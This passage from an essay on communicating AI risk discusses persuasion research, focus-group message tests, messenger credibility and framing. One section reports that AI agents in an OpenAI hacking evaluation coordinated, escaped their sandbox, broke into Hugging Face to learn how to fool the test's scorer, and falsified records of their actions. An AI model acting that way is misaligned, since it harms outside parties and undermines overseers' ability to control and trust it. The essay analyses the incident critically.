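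Averaging also requires people to combine the claims into a single judgement. A reader who treats biased software and runaway agents as separate problems, with separate remedies, could reject the warning about agents without changing their opinion of the software. Linking the two problems may lead the reader to judge them together. A convincing link may strengthen the weaker claim, but an unconvincing one may make readers who doubt the warning about agents doubt the claim about software too. No experiment described here measured which happens more often.

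### The same two claims with different audiences

The strength of an argument depends on the listener. In Obermaier and Koch's example about persuading people to quit smoking, a young person looking for a partner may care more about fresh breath than about lung cancer in old age. The same could happen with messages about AI. Using the invented numbers from earlier, two listeners both start at 5 and rate the strength of the case about hiring software at 8, so both reach 6.5. One finds the warning about agents fairly convincing and rates it at 7, which raises her support to 6.67. The other finds it far-fetched and rates it at 4, which lowers his to 5.67.

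If half of an audience resembled one listener and half resembled the other, the warning would reduce average support from 6.5 to 6.17. A campaigner who looked only at the average would conclude that the warning had failed, although it had worked on half the audience. Such divisions are plausible, given how much American liberals and conservatives now differ in their concern about extinction.

The effect also depends on the listener's initial attitude. If someone already supports safety rules at 8 out of 10, an argument of strength 7 lowers that support to 7.67, even if they find the argument as strong as a neutral listener does. This suggests that a weaker second argument is riskiest with existing supporters. But Obermaier and Koch expect people who care a lot about an issue to rate weak arguments more generously, which would reduce this risk. Their experiments can't settle the question because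 they deliberately chose topics that mattered little to the participants.

Two other features of those experiments limit how far their results apply to AI. The experiments always used three or four weak arguments for each strong one, whereas a speaker who raises both concerns may have only one claim of each kind. In the invented example, adding three arguments of strength 4 would reduce support to 5, while adding one would reduce it to 5.67. The weak arguments also always came first, which could have made the strong one look better by contrast. Sivanathan and Kakkar tested order in a separate experiment with 200 people and found no significant difference between placing minor side effects before the serious ones (5.62) and after them (5.72).

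No published experiment appears to have tested whether people add or average the strength of arguments in messages about AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, no group read about both kinds of risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared single texts, randomly giving each AI expert one of four passages: three warnings about technology and a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a whole event about extinction. They also note that little research has examined whether knowledge of AI risk affects how people respond to structured arguments. Communicators would need that information to predict who will find a second claim weak.

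A direct test would assign people to four groups to read about a present harm, an agentic risk, both or neither, and then ask them all to rate their support for the same law. If people who read both arguments supported the law more than either single-argument group did, the second argument would have helped. If their support fell between those two groups, the weaker argument would have diluted the stronger one. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the drug experiments. They would need four more groups of that size for each additional audience they wanted to study separately.

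## Using a real incident to connect present harms to autonomous agents

In the summer of 2026, the American message-testing firm Engagious tested a script that began with present harms, moved to a real case of AI agents breaking into a company, and only then raised the risk of catastrophe. No published study appears to come closer to testing a message that uses a real case to link present harms to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script worked with men and women of both political leanings, and that the real case had "a sizable persuasive effect". But the tests were focus groups, not an experiment, so it is hard to tell what produced the effect.

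### How the dial tests worked

In a dial test, participants rate a message continuously as they hear it, usually by turning a dial or moving a slider. Researchers then match the ratings to the script to see which words raised or lowered them. Engagious compares the method to an MRI scan and uses the readings to adjust the wording of messages. In 2020 Engagious moved its dial tests online, so one group can include people from different regions.

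The method is better for editing a script than for measuring persuasion. A high rating during a sentence about runaway agents means people responded well at that moment, but they may not believe the sentence a week later. Each rating also depends on what people have just heard, so the same sentence could score differently in another script.

Engagious held its first round on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script it recommends has four steps:

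1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the break-in at Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government measures: federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

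Before the research began, Engagious expected that speakers could gain credibility by starting with familiar problems, then use it to introduce catastrophic risks. In the first round, starting with familiar problems wasn't enough. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

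For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to the firm, participants no longer dismissed future problems as fearmongering. They also brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, possibly because the new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

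### What else could explain the gain

Replacing the executives with the break-in changed two things at once. If conservatives distrusted the executives, removing them might have helped even with nothing in their place. The break-in may therefore account for all of the improvement or only part of it.

Engagious also changed the opening. The claim that "AI is making people dumber" had not persuaded participants in the first round, because those who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber. The second script said instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, especially with liberals. If people average the arguments they hear, a stronger opening could have raised their opinion of the whole script. The admission about science fiction may also have helped by answering an objection before anyone raised it.

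Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its summary gives neither the number of participants nor any dial scores. Readers can't tell how large the "sizable" effect was, or whether chance could explain it. The firm also doesn't describe any group that heard about the future problems first. Its recommended order may be good, but the tests provide no evidence that another order would do worse.

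Engagious does not name a client or funder in the summary. It sells message testing to businesses and advocacy groups, and its website carries praise from an insurance association, a franchise association and the ClearPath Foundation. It tested a "pro-safety" script against a "techno-optimistic" opposition script, which suggests, but does not establish, that it had a client who favours regulation. A message-testing firm also benefits from reporting that its rewriting worked. To its credit, Engagious reports that its first script failed with conservatives and that it had not foreseen the need for a real example.

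The opposition script was weak. Participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food production and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. A better opponent might have argued that the break-in happened in a laboratory test and that the company has since tightened its controls.

The gain was also in how plausible participants found catastrophic risk, and not clearly in their support for policy. Participants in the first round already supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. National support for one of the measures was also high before the break-in. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A campaigner who only wants agreement with such measures may not need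 to mention catastrophe. Worry about catastrophe might still make people rank AI higher among their concerns or accept more costly rules, but Engagious reports no result on either.

How the script presents a measure may matter more to some audiences. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men also worried that rules would bind the United States but not China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

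### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards so the test would show what its models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

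Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of a group of 198 tasks, out of 898 in total, and this group made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. On 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help in an internal service that agents used to install software. Other agents found the request, and the service became a message board.

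Agents then found ways to reach the internet, where they collected login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

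OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June its staff traced unusual activity to agents that were using an improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The best account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by researchers outside the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

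They found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some looked for clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers straight away, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

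This finding has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They inferred motives from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted a neutral body with the powers of America's transport accident investigators. Still, the investigators' account is more informative than guesses based on the damage, because they saw the agents' reasoning directly.

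### How the campaign script described it

Engagious sums up its Hugging Face story as an OpenAI model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and "engaging in deception". A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where a company tests a model. The summary is accurate about the escape and the hacking, but the singular "model" leaves out that hundreds of agents cooperated, which is arguably the more alarming part.

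The word "deception" is more of a problem. Agents did try to hide their cheating, and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries they had created, all of them small, easily noticed tests. But in a summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. One could reasonably argue in the script's defense that falsifying these records is deception whoever the target is, because people rely on them to supervise agents. But someone who hears "deception" in a speech will probably imagine an AI lying to people.

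The script's writers could not have known what the report found about the scorer, because it came out on 26 August, six days after the last dial test. But the agents' lack of malice was already public. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had acted only to solve the evaluation, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At the time, the usual explanation was that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. OpenAI still called that a primary driver in August, but Greenblatt lists the search for solutions among the agents' less common reasons.

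Other accounts also simplified the story. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported "thousands" of agents on the message board instead of about 1,200. The Future of Life Institute (2026) told its newsletter's 60,000 readers that one OpenAI model "broke out of containment and hacked another company", and labeled the incident "loss-of-control".

A campaigner could say instead that AI agents taking a test broke into another company's computers, mainly to find out how the test was marked, and that nobody had told them to. This is nearly as short, and a sceptic who checked it against the METR report would find it accurate. It may also be less frightening, because cheating on a test is an ordinary motive. But warnings about autonomous agents usually describe a system that does damage while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless, and seldom depend on malice. The accurate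 story is a small example of what they describe.

### What the break-in can support

The incident is good evidence that agents can act outside their instructions, and some of the agents recognised that they were doing so. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then added that it served the goal. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", which closely matches the definition of agentic risk.

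The incident is weaker evidence about how often agents behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority joined the message board. According to the LessWrong copy of the report, one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company claims the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

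The break-in shows that agents can hack skilfully, which a criminal or a government might exploit. It does not show that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, and it is far from showing that AI could cause human extinction. In the script's other future problems, people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and the incident provides little evidence about such human intentions. If participants found all of the future problems more plausible after hearing about Hugging Face, as Engagious suggests, they may have been reacting to a general sense of danger as much as to the evidence.

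The advantage of a present case is easiest to see beside the two examples that people usually contrast.

| Case | Who acts | When | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | A person using the system | Now | Applicants' jobs |
| The Hugging Face break-in | The system itself | Now | A company's data and computers |
| A loss of control over advanced AI | The system itself | Later | Humanity's future |

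A speaker who goes straight from the hiring tool to a loss of control changes all three columns at once. If the speaker discusses the break-in before loss of control, the first step changes mainly the actor. An agent has already acted against its instructions, so listeners don't have to imagine it and can't set the subject aside as a problem for later.

Stolen code does not automatically lead to the end of human control, so the second move still has to account for the whole difference in severity. Someone who accepts every detail of the break-in can still ask how agents would get from there to a catastrophe, and why nobody would stop them. The speaker needs a separate argument, for example that more capable agents could spread across many networks and keep working after their developer tried to shut them down. In July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs only after agents had gained full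 control of one of its research clusters.

A sceptic may also reject this connection and draw a different lesson from the same events. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that today's harms from large language models are side effects of "reckless experiments" that companies could avoid by acting responsibly. On that view, the break-in would be evidence about OpenAI's conduct and not about superintelligence. The company's own report partly supports this reading. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of security as well as of alignment, meaning the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend.

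This reading gives campaigners another link to present harms. A firm that sells hiring software without checking it for bias and a laboratory that runs agents without watching them closely have both left outsiders to suffer the consequences of their carelessness. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could accept that comparison and support compulsory incident reporting for both. This link is more modest than the one Engagious tested, because the audience doesn't have to believe in catastrophe to accept it.

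### Separating the incident from the order

An experiment could test whether people are persuaded by the break-in itself, or by the order of presentation, the vivid story or the absence of Musk, Altman and Amodei. Everyone would read the same passage on present harms, the same passage on future risks and the same closing list of measures. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of four passages of equal length to read between the harms and the risks.

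| Middle passage | What comparing it with the break-in would show |
|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | – |
| An equally vivid but openly invented break-in | Whether it matters that the case is real |
| Warnings from the heads of AI companies | Whether Engagious' replacement helped overall |
| Neutral facts about computing | Whether the break-in adds anything to the other passages |

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that vividness may raise concern without any new evidence, so the invented case is necessary. Comparing the executives' warnings with the neutral facts would also show whether the warnings did harm in the first round.

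Half of each group would read about present harms first and future risks last, and the other half would read them in reverse order, with the middle passage staying in place. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of order, and comparing groups that read different middle passages would show the effect of the break-in.

With 200 people in each of the eight groups (1,600 in all), the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two middle passages. Researchers would need about four times as many people per group to detect an effect of that size when testing whether the break-in helps *more* if present harms come first. The 1,600-person version is practical, since it would be less than half the size of the British trial in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

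The researchers should ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much it worries them and whether they believe the message. They should also ask about support for a policy with a stated cost, because support for a simple off switch is already too high to rise much. Among people who read about the break-in, they could use the word "deception" with half and give the other half the accurate motive, then show everyone the METR findings and ask how far they still trust the speaker. That would measure how much exaggeration strengthens the message at first and how much trust the speaker later loses because of it.

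Prior knowledge is a growing difficulty. Few people in the August focus groups had heard of Hugging Face, but an experiment run now would include many who have already made up their minds about it. Researchers could ask beforehand which of several news stories people recognise, and compare those who know the case with those who don't. They could also prepare the study in advance and use the next incident while it is still new to most people. *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that the chief program officer of Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group starting a $1.1 million research programme on how to talk to voters about AI, thinks "more and worse AI incidents" are possible within a year.

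## How the messenger's interests and record affect belief

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a danger some of those leaders have warned about. At least 47% of respondents therefore shared this concern while having little or no trust in the leaders.

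Source credibility depends on perceived expertise, or whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject, and perceived honesty, or whether it thinks the speaker is saying what they believe. The head of an AI company may seem highly expert but not at all honest. Quinnipiac asked only about "trust", so its figures don't show whether people doubt a speaker's expertise or honesty.

Politicians do little better. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21%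 AI companies and 21% an international organisation, while 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. This shows a clear preference for outsiders, though trusting someone to regulate AI is not quite the same as believing their warnings.

Scientists are the obvious choice for an outside messenger. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) grouped 2,519 Americans by how much authority they gave to science as an institution.

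| Regard for science | AI very or extremely risky for society | AI very or extremely beneficial for society |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| High | 48.4% | 36.6% |

People with a high regard for science saw far more benefit in AI, but about as much risk as everyone else. The difference in perceived benefit comes partly from the measure of regard for science, which includes confidence that science and technology are good for society. The risk result is more informative. It suggests that people who doubt scientists are not especially relaxed about AI, though it doesn't show how they would react to a scientist's warning.

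Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) come closer to that question with an experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 Americans a favourable or unfavourable text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated the effect from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how far each text moved the average rating from the control group's.

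| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered a great deal, but the messenger made a significant difference to only one of the study's many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI. Both versions drew on the same expertise, though, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, and neither messenger stood to make money from the claim. The result therefore can't be generalized to a chief executive.

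When one speaker raises both tool harms and agentic risk, listeners may judge the speaker's expertise separately on each subject but carry their judgment of the speaker's honesty from one to the other. A lawyer who has fought cases over biased hiring software may seem to know little about autonomous agents, and an engineer who builds agents may sound naive about discrimination law. Bristow and colleagues recommend acting as a "surprising validator", someone who publicly agrees with the other side when they think it is right. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety did something like this in 2023. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he calls it reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. A listener might take that as a sign of fairness, or suspect him of collecting every available complaint about AI. It is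 unclear which reaction is more common.

### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Companies may gain from frightening people, which should matter to anyone who hears their warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, and then hears a warning about it. The more likely the speaker was to give that warning even if the danger were not real, the less she should raise her estimate.

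| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 80% | 70% | 11% |
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 53% |

In the first row, the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the speaker warns about it in 80 of them. The speaker also warns in 630 of the 900 cases where the danger isn't real. Only 80 of the 710 warnings (11%) are therefore true, which is barely more than the 10% of all cases where the danger is real. The speaker's interest makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, though not false, so the listener has to look at other evidence.

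Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives point to an enormous future danger. This makes today's discrimination and deepfakes look small, he says, and suggests that only the makers of the technology can control it. He considers this a new strategy, different from the one American cigarette executives chose at a New York hotel in December 1953, when they decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries later copied the cigarette companies.

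His main evidence is the sequence of events. An American government document of 2016 and a European one of 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives backed the pause letter, but none of them paused. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. He says she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

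This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits others. ChatGPT appeared between the older documents and the speech, and could have changed officials' minds by itself. The pause letter came from a non-profit, not from the companies. An executive who thinks everyone should stop together might sign sincerely and then carry on when nobody else stops. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and used it, and he doesn't claim a conspiracy. His comparison with the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of catastrophe, could count against him, since it suggests that companies don't usually expect to benefit from fear of their product.

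Besides the investment and political influence that other critics mention, Bristow and colleagues list several ways that companies benefit from talk of existential risk. It makes their products sound powerful, helps them attract recruits, and can lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, while less spectacular products escape regulation. An article in The Conversation makes a similar argument about competitors, citing an admission in a memo, apparently leaked from Google, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over free alternatives. Rules prompted by fear of the technology could then protect these firms from competitors. Media companies also gain readers by covering existential risk.

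Bristow and colleagues point out that companies would get these benefits whether or not the danger is real. An academic with no stake in a company could help it by accident.

The claim that such warnings advertise the product is doubtful for customers. In the environmental experiment, unfavourable messages reduced people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points and did not significantly change their willingness to pay for a chatbot. This is only suggestive, because a warning about electricity is very different from a warning about superhuman power. But some of the industry's allies also complain that warnings put customers off. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Warnings could still impress investors, so anyone who calls them advertising needs to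 specify the audience.

### Speakers with little to gain

The usual reply is that many people who warn, most famously Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have no product to sell. Others, including former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, made personal sacrifices to speak publicly, which puts them nearer the third row of the table. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives. He insisted that this was not a marketing ploy, but Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* notes that some commentators weren't convinced. Resigning is a sacrifice, but a determined sceptic can still suspect a hidden reward.

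Leaders of AI companies have not always promoted fear of AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a very hopeful essay about AI in 2024, while his company was raising money. If fear sold AI, all the companies should have used it, so these cases count against a single marketing strategy for the whole industry, but fear could still suit one firm in particular. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and the Inquirer reports the accusation that safety warnings promote rules in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic answers that good regulation requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

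The line between companies and independent critics is blurry. Two of the safety movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that groups warning of existential risk raise money by persuading donors that the risk is real. He did not question their sincerity, and added that researchers like him have the opposite incentive, because they win grants by promising that better AI will bring benefits. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar suspicion about a survey by AI Impacts, which has received money from funders who support campaigns on existential risk.

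Most speakers have something at stake, but their stakes differ in kind. A charity may keep its donors by exaggerating, while a company may also gain influence over the rules for its own products. It seems wiser for campaigners to disclose who funded a message than to claim they have no interests, because someone else will probably reveal the funding later.

### The companies' calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. This strengthens the reply to the 2023 charge that companies talked about distant dangers to avoid limits on what they were selling. A company that asks for limits on its most advanced work appears to be speaking against its own interest, and listeners would normally give such a warning more weight.

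Whether a call to slow down is against the company's interest depends on the terms. A firm that is ahead may benefit if all its rivals have to slow down as well. A promise to slow down only when everyone else does commits a company to nothing until the others agree, and Kayser-Bril can point out that the signatories carried on in 2023. The calls therefore weaken the theory that such warnings are advertising, but do little to weaken the theory that they protect market leaders. Evidence that a company had given something up on its own, such as a profitable release, would distinguish between the two theories better than another essay could.

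The public seems to have accepted the proposal to slow AI down without coming to trust the people who made it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, The Straits Times reports, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, but 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News also found that people tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly on their own. Quinnipiac measured its 74% distrust about two weeks after Amodei's appeal. There is no earlier figure to show whether the appeal raised or lowered trust, but it plainly didn't make the leaders popular. Executives' warnings had already failed with conservatives in Engagious' focus groups that July.

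Attention to AI rose over the same period. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose five priorities for the president and Congress. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. AI still ranked far behind inflation, which 61% chose. The question measures salience as well as concern. The executives may have contributed to the increase, along with the break-in at Hugging Face, the resignations and the election campaign.

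President Trump's opposition had less effect on his own voters than one might expect. The Blaze reports that in the Public First survey, 44% of people on the right wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted it to continue.

### What failed warnings do to trust

A speaker's record affects whether people believe them, and so do their motives. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, where the public soon finds out whether the forecaster was right. A "cry wolf" effect occurs when people who have lived through false alarms stop responding to real ones.

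In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each simulated night they saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, then decided whether to pay for salt or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Some groups received more false alarms than others. The announcement of the results, carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), describes the 354-participant study as the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect. The effect was moderate, and a slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more and made better decisions.

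The costs in the game explain why a good adviser can't avoid false alarms. In one version from the same laboratory, salt cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so salting saves money on average whenever the chance of a freeze exceeds one in six. An adviser is right to recommend salt at 17%, even though about five in six such nights will not freeze. A manager who sees only the advice will think the adviser is usually wrong, but one who also sees the 17% can tell that the forecaster expected a mild night.

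Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. Several studies of tornadoes, including one by Simmons and Sutter (2009), link frequent false alarms to a weaker response to later warnings, while Dow and Cutter (1998) found no clear effect with hurricanes. A briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) concludes that warnings become less effective at prompting people to act when a hazard has many false alarms, and that openness by the issuing agency can reduce scepticism. Nautilus reports that in Carnation, a small American town, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time an alarm sounded and found nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

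Lost trust may also be slow to return. Joslyn and LeClerc found in 2012 that inaccurate forecasts continued to reduce trust after the forecasts had improved. These experiments involve repeated forecasts, so they don't measure how much trust falls after a single failed warning, and campaigners can't use them to estimate that fall for AI.

### Dated forecasts and exaggerated harms

Forecasts about AI resemble the salt advice in one respect. A catastrophe would do so much harm that a warning can be justified even if the event is unlikely, and most such warnings will look like false alarms. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster who says 10% and another who says 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the listener's confidence in the first should fall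 only from 50% to about 47%, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. A forecaster who had said extinction within the decade was certain would have been proved wrong.

Audiences may remember a warning about a possibility as a firm prediction. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it *could* kill everyone before the end of the decade, but by 2030 a hostile columnist may remember this as a claim that it would. A speaker who stated a probability can cite it in response, but this helps only if listeners heard it at the time.

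The salt experiment probably overstates how much stating a probability would help with AI. Nobody can check an extinction estimate against past extinctions the way weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of nights. A small number can also make people feel safe. In AI Impacts' test of arguments, an appeal to experts who gave extinction a chance of about 5% did worst. A speaker could state the probability along with the size of the loss and a recommended precaution, but it is unknown whether that combination would work for AI.

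Claims about present harms carry a different danger, because opponents can check them at once. A campaigner might say that a hiring program rejects nearly all women, when an audit finds that it scores them slightly lower than men. The true finding might still justify a law. But the correction would embarrass the campaigner within weeks, perhaps while legislators were considering the bill, whereas a forecast for 2035 can't be proved wrong until then. If the weather findings on openness apply, the campaigner should publish the correction before an opponent does.

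Speakers can also lose credibility by failing to warn. In 2023 some critics dismissed rogue AI as a fantasy, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company without being told to. Those critics can fairly reply that a break-in is far less serious than a takeover, but they have more to explain than they did before it happened.

### Whether distrust spreads to a speaker's other claims

The important question for a message that combines both kinds of risk is whether an error about one damages belief in the other. The research on false alarms doesn't answer it, because these studies looked only at trust in the same kind of warning that had been wrong. Players in the salt game lost faith in advice about ice after bad advice about ice, and the people of Carnation stopped trusting a siren after it gave false alarms. Patients who imagined a false positive from a breast cancer test trusted less and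 were more inclined to put off their next mammogram.

Critics argue as though distrust of one claim should extend to a messenger's other claims. New Lines Magazine, for example, sets Musk's warnings about AI beside his promise of a crewed mission to Mars within ten years, which he had been making for more than ten years. This example doesn't show how many readers accept the argument.

There is some evidence that believing a claim about a present harm can change people's opinion of AI in general. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read that AI harms the environment also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale. The result doesn't show that withdrawing the claim would reverse the change, or that people would be less likely to believe the speaker's next warning.

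The outcome plausibly depends on how listeners explain the error. If they think the speaker made an honest mistake about hiring software, they may doubt only her expertise on hiring software. If they think she lied, they have a reason to doubt everything she says, including about agents. Researchers could test this by having people read a claim about hiring software and then one about agents, then telling some of them that the first was an honest mistake and others that the speaker had known it was false. Another group would read the second claim from someone else. If belief in the second claim fell only when the same speaker made both, distrust of the speaker would be the cause. If it fell equally for both speakers, the error would have damaged the credibility of AI warnings in general, including those from campaigners who had no part in it.

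## How describing AI as a tool or as an agent changes blame and perceived danger

How a speaker describes a harm involving AI can affect whom listeners blame for it. Suppose an employer's software turns down a job applicant because she is a woman. A campaigner could describe this event as "the company's system rejected her" or "the AI decided to reject her". The first wording points to the company and suggests a remedy such as compensation or an audit of its hiring. The second points to the software, so the obvious remedy is to repair it or switch it off.

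The second sentence adds "decided", which describes something a person does, and leaves out the company. A writer could make either change alone, as in "the company's AI decided to reject her" or "the AI rejected her". Advice about wording depends on which change affects readers, and most experiments have not separated the two.

*Anthropomorphic language* attributes human traits to a machine. Freire and colleagues explain that a verb such as "say" implies that its subject speaks with intent, so "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as someone who means it. They think such grammar may strengthen, but not cause, people's habit of seeing minds in machines.

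### A test with 815 readers

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science, and analysed the 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, either about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each topic, one group read a human-sounding version and another read a plain one. For example, the human-sounding version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them.

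Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for harm in several short stories. They also rated statements about humans losing control of AI and said how far they thought testing could prevent harm.

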